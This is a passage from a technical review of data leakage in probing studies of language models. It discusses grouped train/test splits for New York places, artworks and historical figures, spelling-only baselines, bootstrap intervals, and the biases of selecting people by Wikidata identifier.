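1. Give every row a group. Buildings in a complex take the complex identifier, and each place that stands alone gets a group of its own.
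2. Merge groups that other evidence connects, such as two rows with the same name and nearly the same coordinates.
3. Assign whole groups to training or test until the test set has about 20% of the rows.
4. Check with a program that no group is on both sides, and compare the two sides for boroughs and types of facility.
5. Choose λ, and the layer if there is a choice, using only training rows and keeping groups together here too.
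6. Fit the probe, score it once on the test set, and compute a confidence interval by resampling groups.

In the first step, if places that stand alone have a blank or zero identifier, a program may treat them all as one large complex and put them on the same side of the split.

For the third step, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which draws on experience with many text datasets, recommends splitting the groups with a stable hash instead of the common method of shuffling them with a fixed random seed. A hash function turns each group's identifier into a number that looks random but never changes, and groups with numbers in the lowest fifth of the range go into the test set. Old groups therefore stay where they were when the dataset grows, whereas with a seeded shuffle, adding a few rows can silently move many old rows from one side of the split to the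 other.

Unequal group sizes also make the size of the test set unpredictable. If 50 of 100 rows belong to one complex and the other 50 stand alone, there are 51 groups. A test set of ten groups drawn at random will have 10 rows about 80% of the time and 59 rows otherwise. Even when the test set is the right size, one big airport or housing project can have a large influence on the score. Assigning the largest groups first, so that each side of the split gets its share of them, reduces this problem, as does averaging the scores over several splits.

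The fifth step is easy to overlook. Gurnee and Tegmark kept complexes together in the test split but chose λ by leaving out one training row at a time. When the LaGuardia hangar is left out, the terminals are still in training, so a small penalty, which makes it easier for the probe to memorise the airport, looks better than it should. This can't inflate the test score, because the test complexes are all new to the probe, but it may have made it slightly worse. Leaving out one complex at a time would fix this.

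Leakage can also make results misleadingly bad. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset with pairs of nearly identical examples that have opposite labels. With a random split by row, a probe at one layer had an accuracy of 0.244, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because each test example resembled a training example with the opposite label. Keeping both examples of a pair on the same side of the split gave 0.56. Buildings in the same complex have nearly the same label, so leakage between them should make results look too good.

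### Confidence intervals for related places

An ordinary confidence interval treats every test row as independent, but rows for buildings in the same complex are not, because a probe that misplaces one LaGuardia terminal will probably misplace the others.

The bootstrap can take this into account. The researcher draws complexes at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set has as many complexes as the original, so some may be repeated and others left out. Each draw includes all the buildings in the complex. The researcher computes R² on the new set and repeats the process, typically 1,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the 95% confidence interval.

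Suppose a test set has 4,000 buildings in complexes of five, and the probe makes the same error for all five buildings in a complex. The test set then has only 800 independent errors, and the correct confidence interval is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as one that counts buildings separately. Real errors within a complex will differ somewhat, so the factor would be smaller.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach but groups by question instead of complex. It keeps all answers to a question on the same side of the split, checks this in code, and resamples questions to compute its intervals. It groups this way because, in earlier versions of the work, other answers to the test questions had ended up in the training data and inflated the results.

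### How much difference the grouping made

Gurnee and Tegmark report New York scores only for the grouped split, and later work by Garg uses the same split, so the size of the leak they avoided has not been measured. A researcher could easily measure it by refitting the probe on a random split of the same activations.

Other datasets give a rough idea of the possible range. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on a dataset with several questions about each person. It measured their performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

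| Detector and model | People kept together | Random split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perturbation method, Llama | 0.908 | 0.917 |
| Perturbation method, Mistral | 0.824 | 0.846 |
| Perturbation method, Qwen | 0.861 | 0.887 |
| Small neural network, Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Small neural network, Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Small neural network, Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 |

The random split added at most 0.03 for the first detector and between 0.14 and 0.19 for the second. Part of the second increase may come from a difference in evaluation procedures between the two scores. Still, the results suggest that the size of a leak can depend heavily on the probe as well as on the data. These numbers can't be applied to New York, where the label is a location and the measure is R².

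### Predicting a location from spelling alone

Grouping prevents a probe from using siblings, but the spelling of a name can still reveal its location. For all six datasets, Garg measured the spelling floor, which is the test R² a predictor reaches when it predicts the label from the name's letter sequences, with no language model.

The predictor gets a count of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. "Queens", for example, has five two-letter sequences, four three-letter ones and three four-letter ones. A short sequence such as "een" also occurs in "Greenpoint", which is in Brooklyn, but "Quee" is a fairly reliable sign of Queens.

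Garg fitted a ridge regression to these counts. Garg also fitted a small neural network and gradient boosting, which combines many simple decision trees, to a version of the counts compressed to 1,024 numbers. Garg chose among the three predictors using part of the training set and scored the best one once on the test set.

The comparison uses the original study's names and the released training and test split. A rerun of the New York probe for the smallest Llama-2 model gave an R² of 0.218, compared with the published 0.219.

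To compare datasets with different floors, Garg calculates the share of the remaining room that the probe recovers:

U = (R² of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the highest R² that anyone could reach from the full name. U is 0 if the probe matches the floor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it scores below the floor. For the smallest Llama-2 model on the world dataset, with a ceiling of 1, the rounded scores give (0.88 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.69. The table has 0.70 because Garg used more decimal places.

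| Dataset | Spelling floor (95% interval) | Probe R², Llama-2 7B | U, 7B | Probe R², Llama-2 70B | U, 70B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| USA | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Artworks | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
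| Headlines | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The intervals for New York and artworks are wider than the others partly because they come from resampling whole complexes for New York and whole creators for artworks.

The world floor of 0.61 is surprisingly high for a method that uses only letters. Place names often reveal their language, which often narrows down the region. The ending "-ów", for example, suggests Poland. Static word vectors do about as well, with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 in Barenholtz's tests. But the Llama-2 probes are far above the floor for the world and the United States, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about location beyond the spelling.

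The order of the datasets also changes. The smallest model's raw scores for historical figures and artworks are nearly the same, but it recovers 46% of the room above the floor for the figures and 75% for the artworks. Garg suggests that the floor for artworks may be low because the split holds out whole creators, so the predictor can't use spellings specific to one creator's titles.

### What the floor and the ceiling leave uncertain

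U depends on two uncertain reference points. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because it can't practically be estimated when locating a place from its name requires knowledge that the training rows don't contain. The true ceiling must be lower for New York, where a name such as "P.S. 1" fits schools in several boroughs. If it were 0.6, the largest model would recover about 11% of the remaining room (0.03 out of 0.27) instead of 4%.

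The floor may be too low, because a better predictor might get more information from the same spellings. A higher floor would reduce U. Garg treats U as approximate because the two errors affect it in opposite directions.

The floor shows how much of the probe's score spelling could explain, but a high floor doesn't show that the score comes from spelling. A model may have learned where a Polish town is from thousands of sentences about it, even though the town's name would have been enough to place it in Poland.

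Spelling alone could fully explain the models' New York scores. The smallest model scores 0.22, below the entire interval for the spelling floor, and the largest scores 0.36, within that interval. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested, based on the largest model's relative improvement, that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that larger models may just be better at using clues in the names.

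The interval from 0.29 to 0.37 covers only the floor's uncertainty, but the probe's score has sampling error too. Both scores come from the same test places, so a sharper comparison would resample the complexes, compute both scores on each resample, and look at the difference. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares its probes this way.

A score below the floor also doesn't rule out that the model has a map of the city. The spelling predictor uses every letter sequence, while the probe uses one activation, which may have lost some of the spelling. A model could therefore have information about some places and still score lower overall because the probe lacks easy spelling clues about others. Giving one predictor both the letter counts and the activations would test this. If it clearly beat the letter counts alone, the activations would have to contain information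 that the predictor could not get from the spelling. Garg discusses this kind of combined test, but the values of U in the table compare the separate scores of the probe and the spelling predictor.

### Clues that recur across complexes

New York's floor is high even though the split never divides a complex between training and test. Garg attributes this to borough names and numbers that recur in place names across complexes. For example, Queens College and Queens Hospital Center are separate complexes, so one can be in training and the other in test. A predictor that has learned to associate "Queens" with the east of the city will then get the test place's location roughly right.

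Numbers in a place's name can also indicate its location. Street numbers in Manhattan rise towards the north, so a predictor can learn that a place with "125" in its name is probably further north than one with "14".

By a rough calculation, borough names alone might be enough. Suppose that knowing the borough explains 80% of the variance in location, and that 40% of the names reveal the borough. If the predictor learned nothing about the other 60%, its R² would be about 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, almost exactly the floor.

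According to Geosupport's guide, One Bryant Park is a building near Bryant Park, and 1 Grand Army Plaza is a building near Grand Army Plaza. Geosupport classes Bryant Park as a stand-alone place, so a split by complex might separate the park from the building, even though the location of one nearly reveals the location of the other. Merging groups that are close together and share a distinctive word would prevent this. A shared word can also mislead, since the LaGuardia Houses, a public housing project, are in Manhattan and LaGuardia Airport is in Queens.

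*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) reports a similar limit in sorting purchases into categories by description. A split that allowed identical items on both sides overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points in all 24 comparisons with trained word-based models. Grouping kept identical items on one side, but near-duplicates and shared brand names still appeared on both, as borough names do in the New York City data.

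Dataset builders therefore have to handle related rows and revealing names separately, as *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* recommends for leakage and confounding clues in general. Deleting "Queens" from the names would remove one clue but make some names ambiguous. Builders can instead keep the names, subtract each borough's average position from the labels and the predictions, as Barenholtz did with countries, and check whether the two still correlate. A positive correlation would show that the probe can order places within a borough, although street numbers could still produce some of the correlation. Holding out a whole borough is a harder test, on which the Llama-2 probes did only slightly better than chance.

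## Songs, films and books and splits grouped by creator

The artworks dataset, labeled "entertainment" in Gurnee and Tegmark's tables, contains 31,321 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. More than half are songs. Gurnee and Tegmark deliberately added a clue to the answer by putting the creator's name before each title. This clue is comparable to a borough name in the name of a New York place, which happens to give away part of the answer.

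### From "It" to "Stephen King's It"

Gurnee and Tegmark took each work's title, release date and creator from DBpedia. The creator is the recording artist of a song, the director of a film or the author of a book. They applied the same page-view cutoff that they used for places around the world. The cutoff probably favours recent works, because the views date from 2018 to 2020, when the page for a minor film from 2019 would have had more views than the page for an equally minor one from 1955.

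Many titles are too generic to identify a work. Lionel Richie released a song called "Hello" in 1984 and Adele released another in 2015, so a probe that receives only the activation for "Hello" can't get both dates right. The models therefore received names that include the creator, such as "Stephen King's It" and "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The creator comes first, as the state does in "Iowa's Dallas County", so the last token belongs to the title and attention has to carry the creator's name forward to it.

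Wikipedia distinguishes works with the same title by adding brackets, as in "It (novel)" and "It (2017 film)". Anyone who takes names from article titles has to delete these brackets, because some contain the release year, which is the label. Garg found that a predictor based on spelling does badly, so not many names in the published dataset can still contain a year.

### How a name dates an unseen song

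A creator's works cluster in time. Stevie Wonder is a fairly hard case because he wrote and recorded hits for decades. Suppose a random split puts six of his songs in training: "Uptight" (1965), "Signed, Sealed, Delivered" (1970), "Superstition" (1972), "Living for the City" (1973), "Master Blaster" (1980) and "I Just Called to Say I Love You" (1984). Their average date is 1974.

The test set contains three more songs: "Higher Ground" (1973), "I Wish" (1976) and "Part-Time Lover" (1985). A probe that has learned to answer 1974 whenever an activation contains "Stevie Wonder" is off by 1, 2 and 11 years, for a total squared error of 126. If the average date in the whole dataset were 1995, always guessing that year would give a total of 945. The probe's squared error is 87% lower than that, even though it uses no information from the model about when Wonder was active.

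The size of this leak depends on how long careers are compared with the period that the dataset covers. If release dates had a standard deviation of 16 years overall and 6 years around each creator's own average, a probe that only recognised creators would reach

R² = 1 − 6²/16² = 0.86

on works by creators it had seen in training. Both standard deviations are guesses, but the result is higher than the scores of the two smaller Llama-2 models.

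### Keeping each creator on one side

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore split the artworks by creator, so all nine Wonder songs go into the same set, training or test. If they are in the test set, the probe is not trained on any of their dates. It can still predict a date near 1974, but only if the activation for a Wonder song resembles those for works by other artists of the same period. That resemblance has to come from the language model or from the wording of the name.

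Bertin-Mahieux, Ellis and colleagues (2011) had used the same kind of split more than a decade earlier in *The Million Song Dataset*, where they predicted release years from measurements of a song's sound. They divided the songs by artist to avoid problems such as the "producer effect", in which a predictor recognises the sound of a particular artist's recordings. Their best predictor reduced the root mean squared error from 10.8 years for a constant guess to 8.8 years, an R² of about 0.34. They left out the artist's name, although they expected it to be informative. Gurnee and Tegmark include the name, so their dataset needs the grouped split even more.

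A grouped split is also easy to lose. *Year Prediction MSD* (Bertin-Mahieux, 2011), the version of the song data released for general use, has 463,715 rows for training followed by 51,630 for testing, with no artist in both. Each row has a year and 90 audio measurements but doesn't name the artist. Anyone who shuffles the rows loses the split and can't restore it from the table, so a released dataset should include a column for the creator.

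### Dating the work or dating the career

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probe reached an R² of 0.79 on the artworks for the smallest Llama-2 model, 0.81 for the middle one and 0.89 for the largest. The nonlinear probe did no better, scoring 0.75, 0.81 and 0.88.

These scores don't show that the models have learned a date for each work. A model may have learned that Stevie Wonder was most active in the 1970s without learning anything about "I Wish". The probe would then predict roughly the right decade, even with a perfect split by creator. The dates have a standard deviation of 16 years, so the scores for the smallest and largest models correspond to typical errors of about 7 and 5 years. This is no better than one might expect from a probe that used only when each creator was active.

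Subtracting each creator's average, as Barenholtz did with countries, would show whether the probe can order works within a career. Another test is to give the model invented titles, such as "Stevie Wonder's Purple Umbrella". If the predictions for these are about as close to Wonder's real dates as the predictions for his actual songs, the probe is mostly dating the artist rather than the song.

### What the low spelling floor suggests

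Garg's spelling floor for the artworks is 0.16, the lowest of the six datasets. A low floor is expected if the grouping worked. With a random split, the spelling predictor could learn thousands of signs such as the letters "Wond", which would be a useful sign of the 1970s. Garg confirmed that the released split groups the works by creator.

Garg writes that the grouping is "possibly" the reason for the low floor, and the caution is justified. Titles may contain few clues to their dates, in which case the floor would be low with any split. Grouping also doesn't guarantee a low floor, since New York's split is grouped too and its floor is 0.33. The missing comparison is a spelling floor for the same artworks with a random split. If that floor were far above 0.16, the grouping would explain the low one.

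The remaining 0.16 probably comes in part from names and titles that are typical of a period. "Lil" at the start of a performer's name suggests a rapper from the 1990s or later, and "Twist" in a song title suggests the early 1960s. Bertin-Mahieux and colleagues point out that the genre label "disco" usually belongs to songs from the 1970s, and that an artist's name can hint at the genre. A split by creator can't remove these clues because many creators share them.

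The floor's wide confidence interval hardly affects the comparison with the probes. Across the interval, the smallest model's probe closes between 71% and 78% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score, and the largest model's closes between 85% and 88%. Static word vectors could contain much more information about an artist's period than letter counts do. Barenholtz tested them on places and historical figures but not on the artworks, so it is unclear how much of these scores simple word associations could explain.

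### Works that connect two creators

A split by creator assumes that each work belongs to one creator and that different creators are unrelated. Both assumptions often fail, as in these examples:

| Connection | Works that can end up on opposite sides |
|---|---|
| Joint recording | "Under Pressure" (1981), listed under Queen and again under David Bowie |
| Band and solo member | The Beatles' "Let It Be" (1970) and John Lennon's "Imagine" (1971) |
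| Novel and film | Peter Benchley's *Jaws* (1974) and Steven Spielberg's *Jaws* (1975) |
| Film remake | *A Star Is Born* by George Cukor (1954) and by Bradley Cooper (2018) |
| Cover version | "I Will Always Love You" by Dolly Parton (1974) and by Whitney Houston (1992) |

Joint recordings can cause the most direct leak, because the same song with the same label can be in both training and test unless the builder removes the duplicate row. The connection between Lennon and the Beatles is less direct because the names share no words. But the two appear together in so much text that a model's activations for them may well be similar, and a probe trained on Beatles songs could then date Lennon's songs a few years too early.

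Shared titles can make a probe's date estimates better or worse. A probe trained on Benchley's novel *Jaws* would be only a year off for Spielberg's film, whereas one that relied on Cukor's *A Star Is Born* would date Cooper's 64 years too early. Cover versions of songs are also common enough to matter. The Million Song Dataset comes with a list of 18,196 of them, grouped into 5,854 works, so a builder can group songs by composition as well as by artist.

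Keeping the split by creator and removing test works that share a co-creator or a title with a training work is more practical than merging all creators who share a work or a title, because the merged groups can become enormous. "Under Pressure" connects Queen to Bowie, "Dancing in the Street" connects Bowie to Mick Jagger, and Jagger connects to the Rolling Stones. After enough steps, much of popular music might be in a single group, which would have to go entirely into training or entirely into test. Comparing the scores before and after removing the overlapping test works would show how much the overlap matters.

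### Which date is the release date?

Release dates are more ambiguous than city locations because a work can have several defensible ones. *The Hurt Locker* was first shown at the Venice film festival in September 2008 and reached American cinemas in June 2009. Jim Croce's "Time in a Bottle" appeared on an album in 1972 and as a single in 1973. Queen released "Bohemian Rhapsody" in 1975 and again in 1991. Stieg Larsson's *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* came out in Swedish in 2005, but a dataset of English names would use the English title, which dates from 2008.

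Gurnee and Tegmark don't describe a rule for choosing among several dates. A careless query can also pair an artist with the wrong date, such as Dolly Parton with 1992, the year Whitney Houston released her cover of Parton's "I Will Always Love You". The safest general rule is to use the earliest public release date of the version in question and to keep any other dates in separate columns.

Training text also contains more than one date for some songs. Gurnee and Tegmark switched off a neuron that tracks release dates and looked for the Wikipedia passages where the smallest Llama-2 model's predictions worsened most. Several of these passages give the date a song came out as a single from an album, for example "was released in June 1993 as the fourth single from the album". An album's fourth single often comes out a year or so after the album. A probe that recovers the album's date would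 then have an error even though the model has learned something true about the song.

Small discrepancies of this kind have little effect on R². The labels have a standard deviation of 16 years, so their variance is 256. If every label were off by a year in a random direction, the mean squared discrepancy would be 1, or 0.4% of the variance. A few large errors matter more. If 1% of the labels were off by 30 years, because of reissues or confused cover versions, the mean squared discrepancy would be 9, or 3.5% of the variance. When time is limited, checking for reissues and remakes is therefore a higher priority than checking for festival premieres.

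Bertin-Mahieux and colleagues dated songs by matching them to MusicBrainz, a public music database. They note that errors could come from wrong matches or from wrong years in the database, but an informal inspection suggested that the labels were mostly clean. They were more concerned that the songs were unevenly distributed across years, with a peak around 2007.

### A later study with a different split

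*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reuses 29,503 of the artworks to probe the smallest Llama-2 model. Its method searches for any smooth function of the date that a linear predictor can recover from the activations, whereas an ordinary probe predicts the date itself. After a rotation that makes them easier to interpret, the functions roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

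Modell describes a 50-50 split into training and test sets and doesn't mention grouping by creator. If the split was by row, a test work whose creator has ten works in the dataset would have a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.5⁹) of sharing its creator with at least one training work. A function that seems to pick out the 1970s could then partly be identifying artists from that decade.

Modell's statistical model also assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else its activation represents, but the date is clearly not independent of the creator's name. Splitting the data by creator would not fix this, but it would show whether the functions carry over to new creators.

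Modell's intervention is less vulnerable to leakage. For 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade, Modell added a vector for a chosen year to the activation at the title's last token and recorded which release year the model then wrote. The vectors made the chosen year more likely, most strongly in layers 8 to 14 of 32, and had no effect from about layer 20 on. Because the chosen years were unrelated to the works' real dates, having an artist's other works in the probe's training data could not by itself produce this result. The experiment is much broader than Gurnee and Tegmark's test of one neuron on three titles, and it is better evidence that the model uses the directions that a probe finds. It does not show whether those directions represent the date of the work or the period of its creator.

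## Historical figures ranked by Wikidata identifier

The historical figures dataset contains 37,539 people, each labeled with their year of death. This label is less ambiguous than a song's release date, which can have several defensible values. Gurnee and Tegmark started from a public table of 1.22 million people and kept, for each decade of death, the 350 with the lowest QIDs (Wikidata's item numbers). They used a low QID as a sign of fame.

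### The table behind the dataset

Annamoradnejad and Annamoradnejad (2022) released the table under the title *Age dataset*. They took data that volunteers had entered about people across all language editions of Wikipedia and inferred each person's birth year, death year, gender and occupation in five steps. They report using machine-learning and text-mining models to collect, predict and clean the data, so a value in the table may be a prediction rather than something an editor recorded.

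The other columns include a short description, the country, the manner of death and the age at death. The people come from more than 300 present or historical regions, but only 107,000 of them, under 9%, are women.

Dates are the most reliable part of the table. The occupations are rough, with Plato and Mahatma Gandhi listed as artists and Pope John Paul II as a researcher. Gurnee and Tegmark kept the occupation column, and any test that leaves one occupation out of training depends on the accuracy of these labels. The country column also contains odd errors, such as Haiti for the American novelist Herman Melville.

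The table includes one of its two creators, Issa Annamoradnejad, who was born in 1992 and has no death year. Anyone who builds on the table should therefore drop rows without a death year. It also helps to check a familiar person's row first, because the column headings are misaligned in one online copy, which lists George Washington's death year, 1799, under "manner of death".

### How Wikidata numbers its items

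Gurnee and Tegmark's rule is to keep the 350 people with the lowest QIDs among those who died in each decade. They describe these as the most famous people of each decade, with fame "imperfectly measured" by the identifier.

Wikidata issues QIDs in increasing order, but not every number has an item. *Skipped item IDs*, a discussion on Wikimedia's bug tracker, Phabricator, began when a user noticed that the next page after Q50450 was Q50464. Any attempt to create an item uses up a number, even if the attempt fails. In one week of late 2020, Wikidata skipped about 1.25 million numbers and gained only about 175,000 items. By May 2021, it had skipped more than 8.7 million numbers in total.

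These gaps do not affect the selection of historical figures, which depends only on the order of the numbers, but they would affect a rule with a fixed limit, such as "keep every QID below one million". One participant in the discussion wrote that the numbers "have no significance" and could just as well be random. Developers also considered a design in which items would no longer be numbered strictly in order of creation, so the order may not always be meaningful.

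The order of the early numbers reflects how the project started. Wikidata opened in October 2012, and at first an item held little more than a name, a description and links to Wikipedia articles on the subject in different languages. The Wikipedia editor The ed17 (2012) reported in *Wikidata reaches 100,000 entries* that the project had taken a month to reach that number, with just over 800 active users. The 100,000th entry was Cadier en Keer, a Dutch village with articles in four languages.

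Bots then took over much of the work. According to a reader's comment under the report, they added another 100,000 items in five days, while people resolved ambiguous names and checked labels. Wikidata had more than three million items by January 2013, when the Hungarian, Hebrew and Italian Wikipedias began to connect to it. The English edition followed in February and all the others in March. By early 2014 almost every Wikipedia article had an item.

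A low QID means that a volunteer or a bot created the person's Wikidata entry early. Volunteers probably thought of famous people first, so the number is somewhat useful as a proxy for popularity. But they also thought of people from their own country or field, and bots added people from whatever lists their operators gave them.

### Testing the lowest-QID rule

Čuljak, Spitz and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea in *Strong Heuristics for Named Entity Linking*. They tried to identify which person a name in a news article refers to when several people in Wikidata share it. One of their methods chooses the candidate with the lowest QID.

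They compared it with other popularity proxies that a researcher can compute without reading the article:

- Site links are an item's links to pages in Wikipedia and its sister projects, so a person with articles in many languages has many of them.
- The property count is the number of Wikidata properties, such as occupation or birthplace, that the item uses.
- PageRank scores an item by the links that lead to it, and gives more weight to links from items that are themselves well linked. Čuljak and colleagues computed it once from links between Wikipedia articles and once from links between Wikidata items.

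The first set of scores comes from Quotebank, a collection of quotations from the news. It covers 245 ambiguous names of people in a hand-labelled sample of articles. The second set comes from AIDA-CoNLL, a standard test that also includes places and organisations. Each score is the share of names for which the method's first choice was correct.

| Method | Quotebank | AIDA-CoNLL |
|---|---:|---:|
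| Random choice | 0.354 | 0.169 |
| PageRank, Wikidata links | 0.673 | 0.517 |
| Lowest QID | 0.727 | 0.554 |
| Property count | 0.788 | 0.536 |
| PageRank, Wikipedia links | 0.824 | 0.607 |
| Site links | 0.829 | 0.588 |

On Quotebank, choosing the candidate with the lowest QID was correct about twice as often as choosing at random, so QIDs contain information about popularity. The method still scored clearly lower than site links, by 0.10, although the 95% intervals (0.67 to 0.78 and 0.78 to 0.88) just touch. On AIDA-CoNLL the gap was smaller, and no method could score above 0.824 because the candidate list sometimes lacked the right answer.

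Čuljak and colleagues mainly recommend the QID for breaking ties, since no two items share a number. They warn that it may fail outside the news and for entities other than people.

Picking 350 people from a decade is harder than the task tested on Quotebank, which was to choose between people who share a name. Those people often differ greatly in fame, as a head of state and a minor footballer do, so even a crude measure can separate them. The historical figures rule has to select from thousands of people whose fame differs much less. The people in Quotebank are also mostly contemporary, so the result offers little guidance on earlier figures such as medieval bishops.

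### Eleven presidents of Chile

The Age dataset lists people in QID order, so its first rows show which people this order favours. Washington, Lincoln, Mozart and Beethoven are four of the first five. But eleven presidents of Chile come before Plato, who is 69th, and the only American presidents in the first 100 are Washington and Lincoln. About a quarter of the first 100 are French, including Claude Bourgelat, an eighteenth-century vet who is more than 40 places ahead of Isaac Newton and Albert Einstein. This is most likely because a few enthusiastic volunteers worked on Chile and France in Wikidata's first days.

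Further down, the list contains runs of related people. Alain de Lille, Albert of Aix, Alberich of Reims, Andreas Capellanus and Arnaut Daniel, all twelfth-century writers or churchmen, occupy five consecutive rows in nearly alphabetical order, as if someone had been working through a list. Later, emperors of the Liao and Jin dynasties of northern China fill 19 of 21 consecutive rows. People in these batches got low numbers because they were added along with the others, regardless of how famous they were.

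For recent decades, the rule selects almost entirely from people added to Wikidata in these first weeks. Among 200 people near the top of the Age dataset (the first 100 and those from 301 to 400), seven, or 3.5%, died between 2000 and 2009. At that rate, the decade's 350 places would be full after roughly 10,000 people. Gandhi is 90th in the table with the identifier Q1001, which implies about 11 identifiers per person. The last place would therefore go to someone with a QID of around 110,000, a number Wikidata reached after about a month. Seven deaths is a small sample, and the true rate could easily be twice or half as high, but most of the bot imports must have come too late to supply anyone for this decade.

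The rule therefore misses famous people whom nobody added in those weeks. It also doesn't account for later fame, because a QID never changes. Dorothy Vaughan, a NASA mathematician who died in 2008, became widely known with the book and film *Hidden Figures* in 2016. Her QID stayed the same, although her name would appear far more often in the training data of a language model trained in 2023 than in that of one trained in 2012.

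People with articles only in smaller languages are also at a disadvantage, since bots usually reached those articles later. This bias does less harm when the model was trained mainly on English text. A Vietnamese poet without an English article probably appears in very little of the training text, so a popularity filter should leave the poet out.

### A quota for every decade

The biases of QID order affect the selection only in decades for which the source has more than 350 people. At 350 people per decade, the 300 decades from 1000 BC to AD 2000 would yield 105,000 people. The dataset has little more than a third of that number because the early decades have fewer than 350 people each.

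Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods of about equal size, which shows where the shortage is. His counts leave out about 950 people whose names contain no word in the GloVe vocabulary.

| Year of death | People | Average per decade |
|---|---:|---:|
| 935 BC to AD 1150 | 6,861 | 33 |
| 1151 to 1385 | 7,334 | 312 |
| 1386 to 1599 | 7,426 | 347 |
| 1600 to 1814 | 7,456 | 347 |
| 1815 to 2021 | 7,507 | 363 |

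Before 1150 the average decade has less than a tenth of its quota, so the rule excludes few people from that period. From the late fourteenth century on, the quota keeps the numbers flat, so they don't measure how many notable people died in each decade.

A single fame cutoff for all periods would have given a very different dataset. Of the first 100 people in the Age dataset, 49 died after 1900 and only four before 1150. If the same proportions held throughout, about half the dataset would be people who died after 1900. With quotas, they make up roughly 12%, and people who died by 1150 make up 19%. The quotas make sense for a study of whether models order people across three thousand years, since a probe would otherwise have few examples from most centuries.

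The drawback is that how well known the people in the dataset are depends on when they died. An obscure abbot who died in 890 stays in, because there is room for everyone from his decade. An equally obscure priest who died in 1890 is ranked against thousands of others and will probably be left out. If a model's activations differ between familiar and unfamiliar names, a probe could improve its score by learning that unfamiliar names tend to be early, without any information about when each person lived. A researcher could measure this effect by predicting the year of death from the QID alone, or from the number of site links.

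### Deaths after 2000

Gurnee and Tegmark describe the dataset as covering deaths from 1000 BC to AD 2000, but Barenholtz found death years from 935 BC to 2021 in the released file. The last row of the table supports the later end date. Each decade is limited to 350 people, so the twenty decades from the 1820s to the 2010s can hold at most 7,000, which leaves at least 507 people in that row for 1815–1819 and 2020–2021. At most 350 of them can have died in the 1810s, so at least 157 must have died in 2020 or 2021. If half of the 1810s places went to people who died in the second half of that decade, the number is about 330, almost the full quota for the 2020s.

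The 2021 end point fits the source, since the first deposited version of *Age dataset* (2022) dates from April 2022 and so could not cover any later year in full.

Up to 1,050 people, or nearly 3% of the file, may therefore fall outside the period in the description. They hardly change an overall score, but they matter for some models, such as Pythia. The research group EleutherAI assembled Pythia's training text in 2020, so a Pythia model can't have learned that someone died in 2021, although a probe may still get close by placing the person among recent figures. A study that follows the published description should filter the file by year first and state how many rows remain.

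### The scores of 2023

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark obtained these R² values on the test set:

| Llama-2 model | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.785 | 0.775 |
| 13 billion | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| 70 billion | 0.835 | 0.839 |

A tenfold increase in model size improves the linear probe by only 0.05, about half the gain for artworks.

The quotas affect these numbers. If the average year of death in the dataset is about 1400, someone who died in AD 1 is 1,400 years from the average and someone who died in 1900 is 500 years from it. Because variance uses squared distances, the ancient person contributes nearly eight times as much to it. A probe can therefore get much of its R² from separating antiquity and the early Middle Ages from everything later. In Barenholtz's rerun, the smallest model's median error was 95 years. These results don't show whether the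 models can order people within a century.

Names alone contain a good deal of information. Garg's spelling predictor, which uses only letter sequences, scored 0.60 on this dataset. Many early figures are rulers, and a ruler's name often includes a country or dynasty, as in "Blanche of Castile" or "Emperor Taizong of Liao". Gurnee and Tegmark moved states to the front of place names but describe no such change for people, so the last token of a Liao emperor's name comes from the name of his dynasty. Barenholtz fitted a probe to the last token's vector at layer 0 of the smallest Llama-2 model, before the model had combined it with anything else in the name, and still got an R² of 0.31.

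Related people can cause leakage, as related buildings and songs do. Gurnee and Tegmark mention grouped splits for New York places and for artworks, but not for historical figures. The Age dataset has nine emperors whose names end in "of Liao", who died between 926 and 1128. If all nine are in the historical figures dataset, a random split that puts any of them in the test set would almost certainly put others in the training set. A probe that answered 1010, their average death year, for all nine would typically miss by about 60 years, which is less than the 95-year median error across the dataset. Keeping each dynasty or family on one side of the split would prevent this leakage. Scoring rulers separately from painters and scientists would show whether the leakage matters.

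### How obscure the figures are

Barenholtz's comparison with Wikipedia is a rough check on the QID rule. He looked up the figures and places in a set of vectors for individual English Wikipedia articles, trained on the April 2018 edition, and found 63% of the figures and 89% of the places. A missing vector usually means that the person had no English article at the time or that few other articles linked to it. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because he matched people by identifier and places by name. Still, the page-view filter for places seems to have kept out obscure entries better than the QIDs and quotas did for people.

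The smallest Llama-2 model scored 0.82 on test figures with a vector and 0.68 on those without. The score for averaged GloVe vectors, which represent only the words in a name, fell by almost the same amount, from 0.53 to 0.40. The names in the second group may be less informative, or its death years may be spread differently, so Llama-2's lower score doesn't necessarily mean that it has less information about those figures.

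### Choosing people another way

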